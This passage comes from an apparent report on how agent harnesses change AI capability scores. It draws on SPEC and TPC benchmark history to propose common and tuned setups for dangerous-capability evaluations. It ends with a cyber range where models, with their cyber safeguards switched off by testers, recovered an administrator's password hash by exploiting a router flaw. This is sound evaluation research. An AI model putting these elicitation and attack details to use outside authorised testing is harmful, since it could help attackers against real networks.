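A single run can mislead. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, its scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

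Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set, probably because of a limit on the length of one response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. 34 attempts ended that way, and all but one failed. In a follow-up on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts with a higher limit, which fits this explanation but could still be chance.

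OpenCode was the best harness for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. The model solved 27 of 45 tasks in each of its two runs with OpenCode, compared with 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent, an average lead of 14 percentage points. If Liu and Han had tested only one of these two models, they could have concluded that OpenCode was clearly worse or clearly better, depending on which one they chose.

An obvious weakness in a harness sometimes has little effect on the score. Because mini-SWE-agent never shortens its history, Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context in 11 of 45 attempts on the hard tasks, but it failed most of those tasks in the other harnesses too. Switching off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but did not lower it in the other two harnesses. This is another reason to be cautious about Starace's results, although 11 points is only five of the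 45 tasks.

Earlier comparisons had reported much larger spreads, but Liu and Han doubt that the harnesses in them were compared on equal terms. In one they cite, by Zheng and colleagues, the same model's scores spanned 27.4 points across five harnesses. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, and 73.4% with a full adapter, so an evaluator who used only the minimal one would have reported a very weak agent.

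The limits that Liu and Han found are only partly reassuring, because a harness effect of 5 points could still account for most of the 6-point gap between models A and B in the earlier example. Four of the twelve comparisons didn't meet even the 5-point limit, and all four involved OpenCode with a Qwen model.

### Small gaps in scores, large gaps in cost

Two other studies of coding tasks found similarly small differences. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks depending on the harness, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. Token use differed far more. With Qwen, the Goose harness used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, while OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many.

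The token gap may partly reflect how each harness counts tokens. The pass rates are also less precise than they look, because the number of tasks solved by some combinations differs by up to 4 points between the paper's tables. Still, there is little sign that the extra tokens improved the results. Liu and Han found much the same on a smaller scale. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, without a detectable gain in tasks solved. If evaluators set the same token limit for all harnesses, differences in token use can affect the scores.

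*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks and ran three models in three harnesses on the 642 that remained. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3. The third model, Inkling, scored 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in a harness called Pi, a gap of 7.5 points. The choice of model explained about nine times as much of the variation in outcomes as the choice of harness, though both explained far less than task difficulty.

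GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so their scores could hardly differ between harnesses. Inkling, which had the most room to improve, also had the largest gap between harnesses. The result is therefore weak evidence of how these harnesses would compare on tasks that the models often fail.

### Pairings of model and harness

On harder tasks, the choice of harness changed which of two models scored higher. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 36 tasks to 31 in the harness OpenHands, a lead of 8 percentage points. In PI, a leaner harness, GPT-6 Astra won by 38 to 19, a lead of 30 points.

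Each result comes from one scored run per task, so some of this is noise. If reruns changed outcomes as often here as they did for Liu and Han, about eight of the 63 tasks would differ between two runs, and changes in opposite directions would mostly cancel. But the gap between the two models moved by 24 tasks, which chance is unlikely to explain.

The logs contain examples of how a harness can affect a run. PI's command line has no time limit by default, so a command that hangs can leave the model waiting until the session ends. This happened in 34 runs across two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands, which protected it from these hangs. OpenHands stops a run when a model repeats the same failing action, and it did so 55 times. In 48 of those cases, Kimi K3 was sending an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi's best score on each of the three benchmarks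 came in the openJiuwen harness, which asks a model to continue after a response is cut off. Of the 100 runs it resumed, 48 went on to earn at least some credit.

A harness feature that makes up for one model's weakness may therefore do nothing for a model without that weakness. A developer's own harness also isn't always the best one for its model. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it by 8 points on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra.

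*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same unevenness in multilingual office work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 stayed within one point across four harnesses. Each score is the best of up to three runs. Counting each task at its best result over three runs narrows Claude's gap from 22.5 points to 14. Part of Claude's lower score in Codex was therefore due to inconsistency, which matters less when an attacker can try again.

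### When the harness changes the question

A harness can also alter the test itself. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three harnesses. The benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The study is large, with about 60,000 scored answers, but it measured behaviour and so provides no direct evidence about dangerous capabilities.

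The ReAct and multi-agent harnesses each lowered measured safety by an average of 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The third harness, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate model call and combines the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

Many of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the harness split a question into separate calls, it usually included the answer options only in the last call, which combined the answers from the others. The earlier calls therefore answered open questions. Gringras tested the effect of question format separately and found that scores on the same questions differed by about 5 to 20 points between open and multiple-choice form. That gap includes a difference in scoring, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged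 the open ones.

The changed format therefore probably explains much of the map-reduce effect, but changing the format doesn't always lower scores. On the bias and sycophancy questions, the open form gave higher safety scores, yet map-reduce lowered the overall score. Some of that drop may have come from converting free answers back into one of the original options. Map-reduce also had opposite effects on different models, which the average hides. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

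The same thing could happen with a multiple-choice test of virology knowledge. If one harness keeps the answer options in the model's input throughout and another removes them, the two models have not taken the same test. More retries or a larger token budget wouldn't fix that. The evaluator would have to read the input each model received.

### Why the results differ

The main comparisons look like this side by side:

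| Study | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Gap between a model's best and worst harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 5 × 3 | 86 GAIA questions, Level 2 | 6 to 28 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 software repairs | 8.5 to 13 points |
| Liu and Han | 4 × 3 | About 445 software repairs | 2 to 9 points |
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 50 command-line tasks | 2 to 8 points |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 software tasks | 1 to 7.5 points |
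| Li and colleagues | 5 × 4 | 63 hard command-line tasks | 6 to 27 points |
| *PolyWorkBench* | 8 × 4 | 67 multilingual office tasks | 1 to 22.5 points |

Some of the spread comes from how much the harnesses in each study differed. Zhang and colleagues compared a bare harness with an elaborate one, and Starace's baseline had different tools. Vats and Golev removed one source of difference by giving all three harnesses nearly the same instructions and the same written advice on how to work. Liu and Han used mature products that all let the model run commands. But maturity doesn't guarantee similar scores, since most of the harnesses Li and colleagues tested were finished products too.

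Longer and harder tasks give a harness more chances to affect the score. Opus's gap in Starace's study grew from 3 points on Level 1 to 28 on Level 2. Kimi K3's score varied by 1.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where it solved nearly everything within a limit of 50 minutes per task, and by 17.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4, which allows eight hours. The harnesses weren't the same in both studies, so the difference can't all be attributed to task length. Liu and Han found no average advantage for any harness, even on their hardest tasks.

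Noise accounts for many of the small gaps. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which scores varied by up to 6 points across ten runs of the same model in the same harness. A 3-point lead in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one harness is better than another. Noise can't easily explain the gaps of more than 20 points, which could distort a safety decision the most.

The rest comes largely from how particular models perform with particular harnesses, which an average over models hides. When Li and colleagues moved Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra from OpenHands to PI on Terminal-Bench 4, Claude lost 27 points and GPT gained 11, so their average fell by only 8. That average may be useful for choosing one harness for a whole company, but comparing Claude with GPT requires the two separate numbers. Although Liu and Han found that no harness leads overall, the choice of harness can still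 determine which of two particular models scores higher.

Whether the harness or the model matters more depends on how far apart the models are. The evidence supports Zhang and colleagues at least in that a change of harness can reverse the order of close rivals. A change of harness is less likely to reverse a large difference between generations. On Irregular's easy cyber challenges, the success rate rose by 49 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which is more than any gap in the table. The 22-point rise on the hard challenges is within the range that a badly matched harness has produced elsewhere.

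### Cyber and biology tasks

These numbers may not apply to cyberattacks or biology, because none of the experiments was designed to measure a dangerous capability. The closest test is a group of six tasks on security, forensics and data recovery in Vats and Golev's set. Across both models, Goose succeeded in one of twelve attempts and OpenCode and OpenHands in two each, a difference too small to support any conclusion about harnesses.

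The harness probably has a large effect on scores in cyber tests. A long attack gives a harness many chances to fail, as the practice-server example showed, and OpenAI and AISI have already seen cyber scores rise with compaction and larger token budgets. To learn whether the harness can also change which of two models looks more dangerous, someone would have to run both models repeatedly on the same attacks in several harnesses.

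## Choosing a common setup and a tuned setup

Anyone who runs models A and B on the same attacks has to choose a harness for each. Using one harness for both keeps the conditions equal but may hold one model back. Tuning a harness for each model shows more of what both can do, but the scores then reflect two different setups. SPEC faced this choice with compilers in the early 1990s and ended up with two scores for each machine.

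### How SPEC came to publish two scores

SPEC's 1992 benchmark suites, SPEC92, contained 20 programs, six for integer arithmetic and 14 for floating-point arithmetic. Vendors could choose compiler options, or flags, separately for each program, and by late 1993 they were doing so for all 20. That December, a trade-press editorial listed the flags that one vendor had used for a single floating-point program. They set 18 parameters, many with a wide range of values. One controlled how many times the compiler should unroll a loop, which means repeating the loop's body in the code so that the processor spends less time on counting and jumping. Vendors searched for good combinations of flags because their benchmark scores depended on them. According to the editorial, most customers just turned on the highest general level of optimisation they could tolerate.

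Some flags were risky as well as obscure. For example, they told the compiler to assume that two pointers never refer to the same memory. This allows faster code, but the program may crash or give a wrong answer if the assumption is false. Some vendors also converted single-precision numbers to double precision, because certain new chips handled the larger format faster. A customer who did the same with large arrays would have needed twice as much memory for them. John Mashey of Silicon Graphics, one of SPEC's founders, compared such tuning to judging an ordinary car by how it performs with a professional driver, a closed track and rocket fuel.

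The editorial accepted that a good compiler was a real part of a system's performance. It proposed one score that required the same options for every program, and a separate set of benchmarks with almost no limits, mainly for scientific users. It said SPEC92 was past saving and the change would have to wait for the next suite.

SPEC moved sooner, when its steering committee decided in January 1994 to add "baseline" results to SPEC92. Reports had to include them from June, according to SPEC (1995). The trade publication Tech Monitor traced the new rules to a proposal from Hewlett-Packard. Baseline, later shortened to "base", was meant to show the results a less sophisticated user would get, and SPEC expected vendors to endorse the options they used for it to their customers. The older, looser rules still applied to tuned results, which SPEC now calls "peak".

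DiMarco (1995), in *SPECmark table*, collected both kinds of score from press releases, newsletters and online posts. On the systems that have both, the tuned score is 3% to 15% higher than base for integer programs and 4% to 18% higher for floating-point programs. Three of the floating-point results show how unevenly tuning could help:

| System | Base | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC 2100 4/200 | 154.3 | 161.0 | 4% |
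| HP E55 | 149.9 | 163.4 | 9% |
| DEC 600 5/266 | 362.6 | 428.8 | 18% |

The DEC 2100 is about 3% faster than the HP machine in the base results and about 1.5% slower when both are tuned. These gaps are small, and DiMarco did not verify the figures. Still, a buyer could have reached opposite conclusions about which machine was faster, depending on whether they saw the base or the tuned results.

Vendors seem to have preferred to publicize tuned results. Tech Monitor reported in early 1995 that SPEC had retreated from mandatory disclosure and asked only that base results be "available". Andrew Allison, who published a newsletter on benchmarks, had found no vendor that included base results in its press releases or product materials. Tech Monitor's report is hard to reconcile with SPEC's own account, unless the requirement applied to formal reports and not to publicity. Some base results did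 become public. DiMarco lists 27 entries, 12 of them from DEC, compared with more than 150 in his table of tuned scores.

The next suite, SPEC95, required every report to include base results and made tuned results optional. SPEC's *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks* also describes a limit of four compiler options in base, not counting any needed to make a program run. A vendor could therefore no longer submit 18 settings as something an ordinary customer might use. SPEC admitted that the number four was arbitrary and said the limit was meant to discourage long and arcane lists.

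### What the base rules require today

The 2026 rules drop the limit of four and restrict the kinds of option instead. In base, a tester must use the same compiler, libraries and flags, in the same order, for all programs of one language in a suite. For example, the C programs may have different flags from the Fortran programs, but not from each other. Run-time conditions, such as the size of memory pages, must also be the same for every program. Peak allows separate choices for each program.

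Base also excludes feedback-directed optimisation, in which a tester compiles a program, runs it on sample data, records which parts run most and compiles it again using that record. Peak allows this, but only with the training data that SPEC supplies, not the data used for the timed run. Base excludes it because even users who care about speed may not want to prepare sample data and build every program twice.

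The unsafe options of 1993 are now called assertion flags. They give the compiler information it has not worked out from the source code, such as the claim that pointers never overlap. SPEC bans them from base because nobody should apply them to a working program without careful checks. The exception is a flag asserting that the code follows the language standard, which SPEC allows if the tester applies it to every program in that language and all the answers are still correct.

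Some programs won't run on some machines without changes. For instance, two machines may store the bytes of a number in opposite orders, so a program may need alternative source code for one of them. SPEC calls the options that solve such problems portability flags and lets them differ between programs even in base. A SPEC committee has to approve each flag, and normally does so only if the program can't be built and run successfully without it. If a portability problem appears in several programs, the tester must solve it the same way in all of them. When a flag selects alternative source code, SPEC looks for code that doesn't affect performance.

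The rules now ban two of the practices that the 1993 editorial complained about, even in peak. Testers may not use flags that name a particular routine in a benchmark, and with narrow exceptions they may not change the size of a data type. The rules against benchmark specials apply to both base and peak scores.

A tester may publish a base score alone, but SPEC accepts a peak score on its website only if a base score comes with it. Someone who publishes a peak score elsewhere must supply the base score on request. If a result page has both scores, the tester must produce them in a single session on the same machine, so the tester can't use a better-prepared machine for one of them. A tester who doesn't want to tune can report the base result as peak, because the peak rules allow everything the base rules allow.

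Base lets each vendor choose its own compiler, but the vendor must use one configuration for many programs. Intel can use Intel's compiler and IBM can use IBM's, each with the flags it recommends. This matters for AI evaluation because requiring the same harness for every task is different from requiring the same harness for every model.

### Dividing by preparation and by what may change

The TPC split its TPC-D benchmark based on how much a tester could prepare. TPC-D tested long analytical queries on business data, and the set of queries was published. Database vendors learned to compute and store much of each answer in advance, so a query could look up a short summary instead of searching a huge table. This helps a company that runs the same sales report every Monday, but not an analyst who asks an unexpected question.

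In 1999 the TPC replaced TPC-D with two benchmarks. TPC-R represented regular reports and allowed testers to prepare for known queries. TPC-H represented unplanned questions, but its queries were public too, so the TPC restricted the indexes and stored summaries that testers could build. AI evaluators can similarly forbid engineers who have already seen the tasks from adding task-specific help to the harness. TPC-H outlasted TPC-R, which the TPC retired in 2005.

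MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for machine-learning hardware and software, has a closed division and an open one. In the closed division, everyone runs a model equivalent to the same reference model, so that differences in results come from the chips and their software. The open division lets entrants change or retrain the model. This allows ideas that the closed rules exclude, but a faster result could come from either a smaller model or a better chip. AI evaluators have the reverse problem, because they want to compare models while holding everything else fixed.

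### Two scores for each model

For a dangerous capability evaluation, the two scores would come from a common setup and a tuned setup. In the common setup, every model runs in the same harness with the same budget. In the tuned setup, engineers choose or build a harness for each model and try to get the highest score they legitimately can. In the earlier notation, with *H*₀ as the common harness, the scores for model M are

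common(M) = *S*(M, *H*₀), and tuned(M) = the highest *S*(M, H) among the permitted harnesses.

If *H*₀ is one of the permitted harnesses, the tuned score can't be lower than the common one. Including it follows SPEC's rule that a base result can also count as a peak result.

The invented models in the earlier table show why both scores are useful. A led by 58% to 54% in the common harness, but B led by 71% to 66% when each model used its best harness. The tuned scores alone would not show that B gained 17 points from the change and A gained only 8. The two sets of scores together still don't explain why B gained more. B may benefit more from a good harness, the common harness may suit it badly, or the engineers may have worked harder on its tuned harness. Whatever the reason, 71% is the right score for B when officials are deciding on safeguards against a well-equipped attacker.

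Several base rules carry over to the common setup almost unchanged. The harness should use the same prompts, tools and limits for every task in a suite, so that nobody writes a special prompt for a server that a model keeps failing to break into. The prompts should also leave out hints, which are the equivalent of assertion flags. If the prompt for the practice web shop points to the login page, the model gets information it should have found for itself. A general statement that the server is an authorised practice target is acceptable, because it applies to every task and removes a reason to refuse. Feedback from trial runs belongs in the tuned setup, and those runs should use practice tasks separate from the scored ones.

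For safety decisions, however, SPEC's publication rule has to be reversed. SPEC made base scores compulsory because vendors were happy to advertise their peak scores anyway. A developer near a safety threshold may prefer not to publish its tuned score, so that score should be compulsory. Anyone who claims that one model is more capable than another should publish the common score too.

SPEC's rule allowing vendors to report base as peak would also create a loophole here. A processor vendor that skips tuning hurts only its own score, but an AI developer could skip tuning, report 54% for both setups, and appear to have met both requirements. A tuned score therefore needs some evidence that people tried to raise it.

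Tuning a harness for each model takes more work than finding one good harness and using it for all of them, but there is some evidence that it improves performance. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly revises a harness for a particular model. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the changes the process kept required stronger evidence that a task was finished before the run could end. For GPT-6-sol, the changes focused on recovering interrupted sessions and showing the model what it had already changed. Each model did better in its own harness than in the other's on both benchmarks tested.

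In *HarnessCompass* (2026), researchers developed a harness using only GPT-5.4 and then gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude scored 73.8% with it, up from 70.0% with a bare harness that had only a command line. Good engineering can help both models and still leave more to gain from fitting the harness to each, and this result doesn't show otherwise, because the comparison didn't include a harness developed for Claude. An evaluator with little money could reasonably start from a harness tuned on another model, as long as nobody treats the result as the most the new model can do.

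### The objection that no harness is neutral

A common harness may still favor one model over another. Developers increasingly train models to act as agents, and they do so in a harness with its own tool names, message formats and workflow. If A's developer trained it in a harness much like the common one and B's developer did not, the test would favor A because of that practice.

The largest losses appear in a study of software repair by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*. They tested four open models that other teams had fine-tuned for coding, and the two general models these were built from, in four harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one harness that it had not trained in. The study's main example is a Nebius model trained on runs recorded in OpenHands, which solved 49.7% of tasks in OpenHands and 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent,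 a loss of 29 points.

The fine-tuning didn't cause all of that loss, as the scores of the same model before fine-tuning show:

| Harness | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 24.5 points |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 19.2 points |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 8.2 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 6.4 points |

The original model already scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, so fine-tuning accounts for about 18 points of the 29-point gap. Fine-tuning also helped in all four harnesses. The model learned something general about repairing software, plus something that was useful mainly in OpenHands and, to a surprising degree, in Claude Code. Thangarajah and colleagues took both OpenHands scores in the table from published results and did not rerun the tests, so part of the gap could come from differences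 in how the tests were done.

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that untrained models' scores vary far less between harnesses. That is true of every model they tested when the difference is measured in percentage points, but it is less clear when the difference is measured as a proportion of the score. The other general model, Qwen3-32B, had none of this training but still lost nearly three quarters of its score, falling from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent. A minimal harness seems to be hard for weaker models whatever their training.

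Even when a model has been trained in several harnesses, an evaluator can't assume that it will perform equally well in every harness. One of the four models had learned from runs in many formats. It scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code, but 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) offers a way to describe what is going on. It splits an agent's performance in two:

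performance = ceiling(H) − mismatch(M, H).

The ceiling is the best that any model could do in a given harness, and the mismatch is how far the actual model falls short of it. Training a model inside one harness reduces the mismatch for that harness but doesn't change the ceiling. In one example with small web tasks, a new harness that batched clicks together raised the ceiling slightly but increased the mismatch by about ten times as much, so the model did worse. After further training in the new harness, the same model did better than it had in the old one, so anyone who had tested it only before that training would have rejected the better harness.

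When two models run in one harness, the ceiling is the same for both and cancels out. What remains is the difference between their mismatches:

*S*(A, H) − *S*(B, H) = mismatch(B, H) − mismatch(A, H).

A mismatch can come from lack of skill or lack of practice, and evaluators can't tell which from the score. Briefly training the model in the common harness would help them find out. If B catches up after a few hundred practice runs on unrelated tasks, it probably lacked practice. Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a closed model, but its developer can, and so could anyone who stole its weights.

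How far this applies to the leading models is less certain. The models in the *DCAS* study have about 30 billion parameters, and small teams had fine-tuned them on narrow collections of runs. Liu and Han tested whether stronger models do better in their developers' own harnesses and found little advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set of tasks, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the others, which could be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, which was in the middle of its results in other harnesses.

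Those are all software repairs, which models practise heavily, and Opus solved more than 93% of the larger set in every harness, so its scores could differ little between them. On the multilingual office tasks of *PolyWorkBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored more than 22 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code. Home advantage therefore exists for some models on some tasks, but an evaluator can't predict it from which company made the model. Given this objection, evaluators shouldn't treat one common score as a neutral measurement, but they can still use common harnesses if they check how much the choice of harness matters.

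### Several standard harnesses

The simplest check is to test both models in more than one harness, as OpenAI's playbook allows. With three harnesses, a reader can see whether model A beats model B in all of them or only in the one that resembles A's training setup.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) ran five models on 107 medical tasks, three times in each harness, for 8,025 runs in all. In one group of tasks, Hermes was the best harness for three models, Codex was best for Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B, and Claude Code was best for GPT-OSS-120B, although that model comes from a rival company, OpenAI. Across the five models, however, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness did in every group of tasks. Changing the harness should therefore mainly affect the ranking of models with similar scores.

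This only works if the harnesses differ from one another. Three harnesses with the same tool format and the same way of planning would mostly share the same biases. For comparing two companies' models, a sensible choice would be each company's own harness and a third that neither of them built. Suppose model A beats model B by 66% to 57% in the harness from A's maker, and B beats A by 64% to 61% in the harness from B's maker. Each model wins in its own maker's harness, so the test hasn't shown which is more capable. If B had scored only 58% in its own maker's harness, A would have won in both, and the advantage of running in its own maker's harness could not explain A's lead.

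Running more harnesses costs more and tempts evaluators to report the best result. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If a model is equally good in three harnesses, and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the best of the three will be about 2.5 points above the truth on average. Evaluators also should not compare one model's best score from five harnesses with another's best score from two. For the common score, they should publish the result from each harness. They should keep the maximum for the tuned score, where they can confirm it with a new run.

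### Repairs that don't count as tuning

Some failures in a common harness have so little to do with capability that it makes no sense to leave them in. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, another model in the *DCAS* study, scored 52.6% in OpenHands, 44.2% in Claude Code and 8.4% in OpenCode. OpenCode could not read the format of the model's tool calls, so in most runs the model never managed to do anything. The 8.4% reflects this incompatibility and is useless as an estimate of how well the model repairs software. In a test of cyberattacks, such a score would make the model look safer than it is.

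An evaluator could adapt SPEC's portability rules to allow a repair without allowing tuning. The evaluator would show that the model can't operate in the harness without the repair, choose the version least likely to help in other ways, and apply it wherever the same fault appears. A converter that puts B's tool calls into the harness's format meets these conditions. Thangarajah and colleagues built software that does much of this conversion by translating messages between a harness and a model in both directions, without changing the harness.

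Two models also failed every request at first because their context length clashed with a limit built into Claude Code. After a fix, they solved 33.4% and 50.8% of the tasks. Without it, the test would have recorded a score of zero for both.

Some changes raise a model's scores without repairing anything. When Thangarajah and colleagues asked two of the models to write a plan before starting work, the models' scores rose by about 2 points. Both could already operate without the plan, so an evaluator should either give the planning step to every model or keep it for the tuned setup. As a working rule, a repair may change how the harness reads and delivers messages, but not what advice the model receives.

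A harness that stops when a response reaches the length limit will hurt a model that writes long responses, as OpenCode seems to have hurt one of the Qwen models in Liu and Han's study. Because the model can still operate, a fix would probably be unnecessary under SPEC's test. But running out of space in one message is weak evidence that a model can't carry out an attack. The safest course is to change the harness for all models and rerun them. Evaluators who change it for only one model should report that model's score with and without the change.

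Repairs also need somebody to approve them. SPEC has a committee whose members include competing vendors, each with a reason to object if a rival's portability flag looks too helpful. AI evaluators mostly approve their own repairs. They tend to look harder for faults when a score seems too low, so a model expected to be strong may get more repairs than a little-known one. Running the same short set of compatibility checks on every model before the scored tasks would reduce this bias.

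### The maker's own harness as a minimum

OpenAI asks outside evaluators to use Codex as a "common floor" for its models. This means running at least one baseline through the agent software that users are likely to have, rather than relying only on a stripped-down interface to the model. SPEC's base configuration is similar. The manufacturer names a setup that it would recommend to ordinary customers, and the tester uses it for every benchmark.

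Testing OpenAI's models in Codex is a sound minimum for elicitation because Codex is public, so an attacker who can use an OpenAI model can generally use Codex too. A safety test that gives the model less than this leaves out help that an attacker could get for free. The same minimum would make sense for Anthropic's models in Claude Code, and for any other developer that offers a harness with its model.

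The public product is only a minimum for the tuned setup, though. Li and colleagues found that a model sometimes does better in a harness its developer didn't build. A developer may also keep better harnesses to itself. Evaluators who treat the public product as the tuned setup could miss much of what a skilled attacker would add.

The minimum also doesn't produce a fair comparison by itself. With A in Codex and B in Claude Code, each model has the software its maker recommends, but the six-point gap between them again reflects both the models and the harnesses. This is a legitimate comparison of two products, like a SPEC base comparison of two computers with different compilers, but a claim about the models alone needs the common setup too.

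OpenAI also suggests Codex for comparing coding agents, saying that an open-source harness like it can give different systems the same loop and tools. Because the code is open, rivals can inspect it and propose fixes. But Codex has model-specific instructions, so using it as the only common harness would be like asking every processor vendor to use Intel's compiler. Using it as one of several common harnesses would be more defensible.

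These measures solve different parts of the problem, so an evaluator can combine them. Repairs come first, because without them a low score may mean only that the model and harness could not communicate. The evaluator can then use a set of standard harnesses, including the makers' own, to produce the common scores and see how much the ranking depends on the choice of harness. The maker's harness is also the minimum starting point for the tuned score, which counts as tuned only if someone keeps improving the setup from there.

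### When the common setup changes

A common harness eventually has to be replaced, because models start to need tools it lacks or the software becomes difficult to maintain. Results from the new harness can't be compared with the results of models tested on the old one.

For example, when METR updated its time horizon estimates to Time Horizon 1.1, it added tasks and moved from a testing framework called Vivaria to one called Inspect. It reported the change and, according to OpenAI, re-evaluated models in the new setup. Readers could then compare new estimates with others made in the same way, instead of comparing a model tested in Inspect with a predecessor tested in Vivaria.

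Retesting models on the new version makes their new scores comparable with each other, but doesn't show why they differ from the old ones. If a model's time horizon went up between versions, the cause could be the added tasks or the new framework, because both changed at once. An evaluator could separate the two effects by running models on the old tasks in the new framework before adding any tasks. Two or three models of different strengths might be enough to reveal a large shift, though a fault that affects only one model could still go unnoticed.

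SPEC is stricter about mixing versions. It provides no formula for converting scores from its 2017 suites to the 2026 ones. Three months after announcing the new suites, it requires any 2017 result submitted to its website to come with a 2026 result, and after six months it stops accepting 2017 results. Vendors can run both because the old machines and the old suites still exist. AI evaluators may not be able to, because a developer can withdraw a model from its servers. Evaluators who expect to change their harness should retest older models while they still have access, and leave any model they couldn't retest out of the new ranking.

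## Setting tools, starting conditions, budget and tuning effort

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when both run in the same harness. A harness has settings, such as which tools it offers and when it cuts off a run, and a setting that doesn't affect one model's score may sharply lower another's. Evaluators also have to decide where in the target network an attack begins and how much effort to put into tuning for each model.

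### Tools and context

Giving two models the same tools can be difficult. Two of the harnesses in Starace's GAIA study included a web search tool that sent queries to the model provider's own search service where one existed. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models could therefore get different pages from a tool with the same name. Starace also had to patch the testing software before Gemini could use its search alongside the other tools. Using each provider's search is reasonable for comparing products, because ordinary users often get it too. A comparison of the models alone would need one search service for all of them, or a saved set of pages.

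Taking a tool away from every model also affects some models more than others. In a cyber test, losing internet access hurts a model that would have looked up the manual for an obscure protocol more than one that has memorised it. Evaluators have good reasons to keep an attacking model offline, but a real attacker would have the internet, so a saved library of manuals is a sensible substitute.

Compacting the history affects what a model remembers and how many rounds it can run on a given token budget. Many harnesses resend the whole history every round, so an evaluator who counts every token the model reads counts the early steps again each time. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens. After 300 rounds the history is 600,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 90 million in total. If the harness cuts the history to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000, the same 300 rounds use about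 16 million. A limit of 50 million tokens would stop the run without compaction at about round 223 but let the run with compaction finish.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performs better with compaction, and attributes this to the summaries preserving relevant context. Under a tight token limit, the tokens that compaction saves could also improve performance. The finding covers only GPT-5.5, and a rival model may perform well without compaction.

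Models also differ in how much history they can hold. In Starace's study, Claude Haiku and Sonnet had context windows of 200,000 tokens, which the history sometimes exceeded. Starace dealt with this by dropping the oldest tool results first, but only when rerunning failed attempts, so only some runs had this help.

If an evaluator compacts every model's history at 150,000 tokens, a model with a million-token context window loses detail it could have kept. Compacting at the same fraction of each window seems fairer, because the window is part of the model. In the common setup, each model should also write its own summaries. An attacker could use a different model that writes better summaries, so evaluators should try doing the same in the tuned setup.

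### Starting conditions

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range so far, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps. Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many attack tools. The model had a network connection but no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the administrator of the research division's Windows systems. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, gave the models no internet access and told them only the objective.

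The run counts below come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the medians from Zorz:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models had an easier start than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's configuration let them fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI treats this as assumed compromise, as if the attacker already had a foothold. Automated protection software was running, but no security staff watched for or responded to the attack. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly inside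 the simulation.

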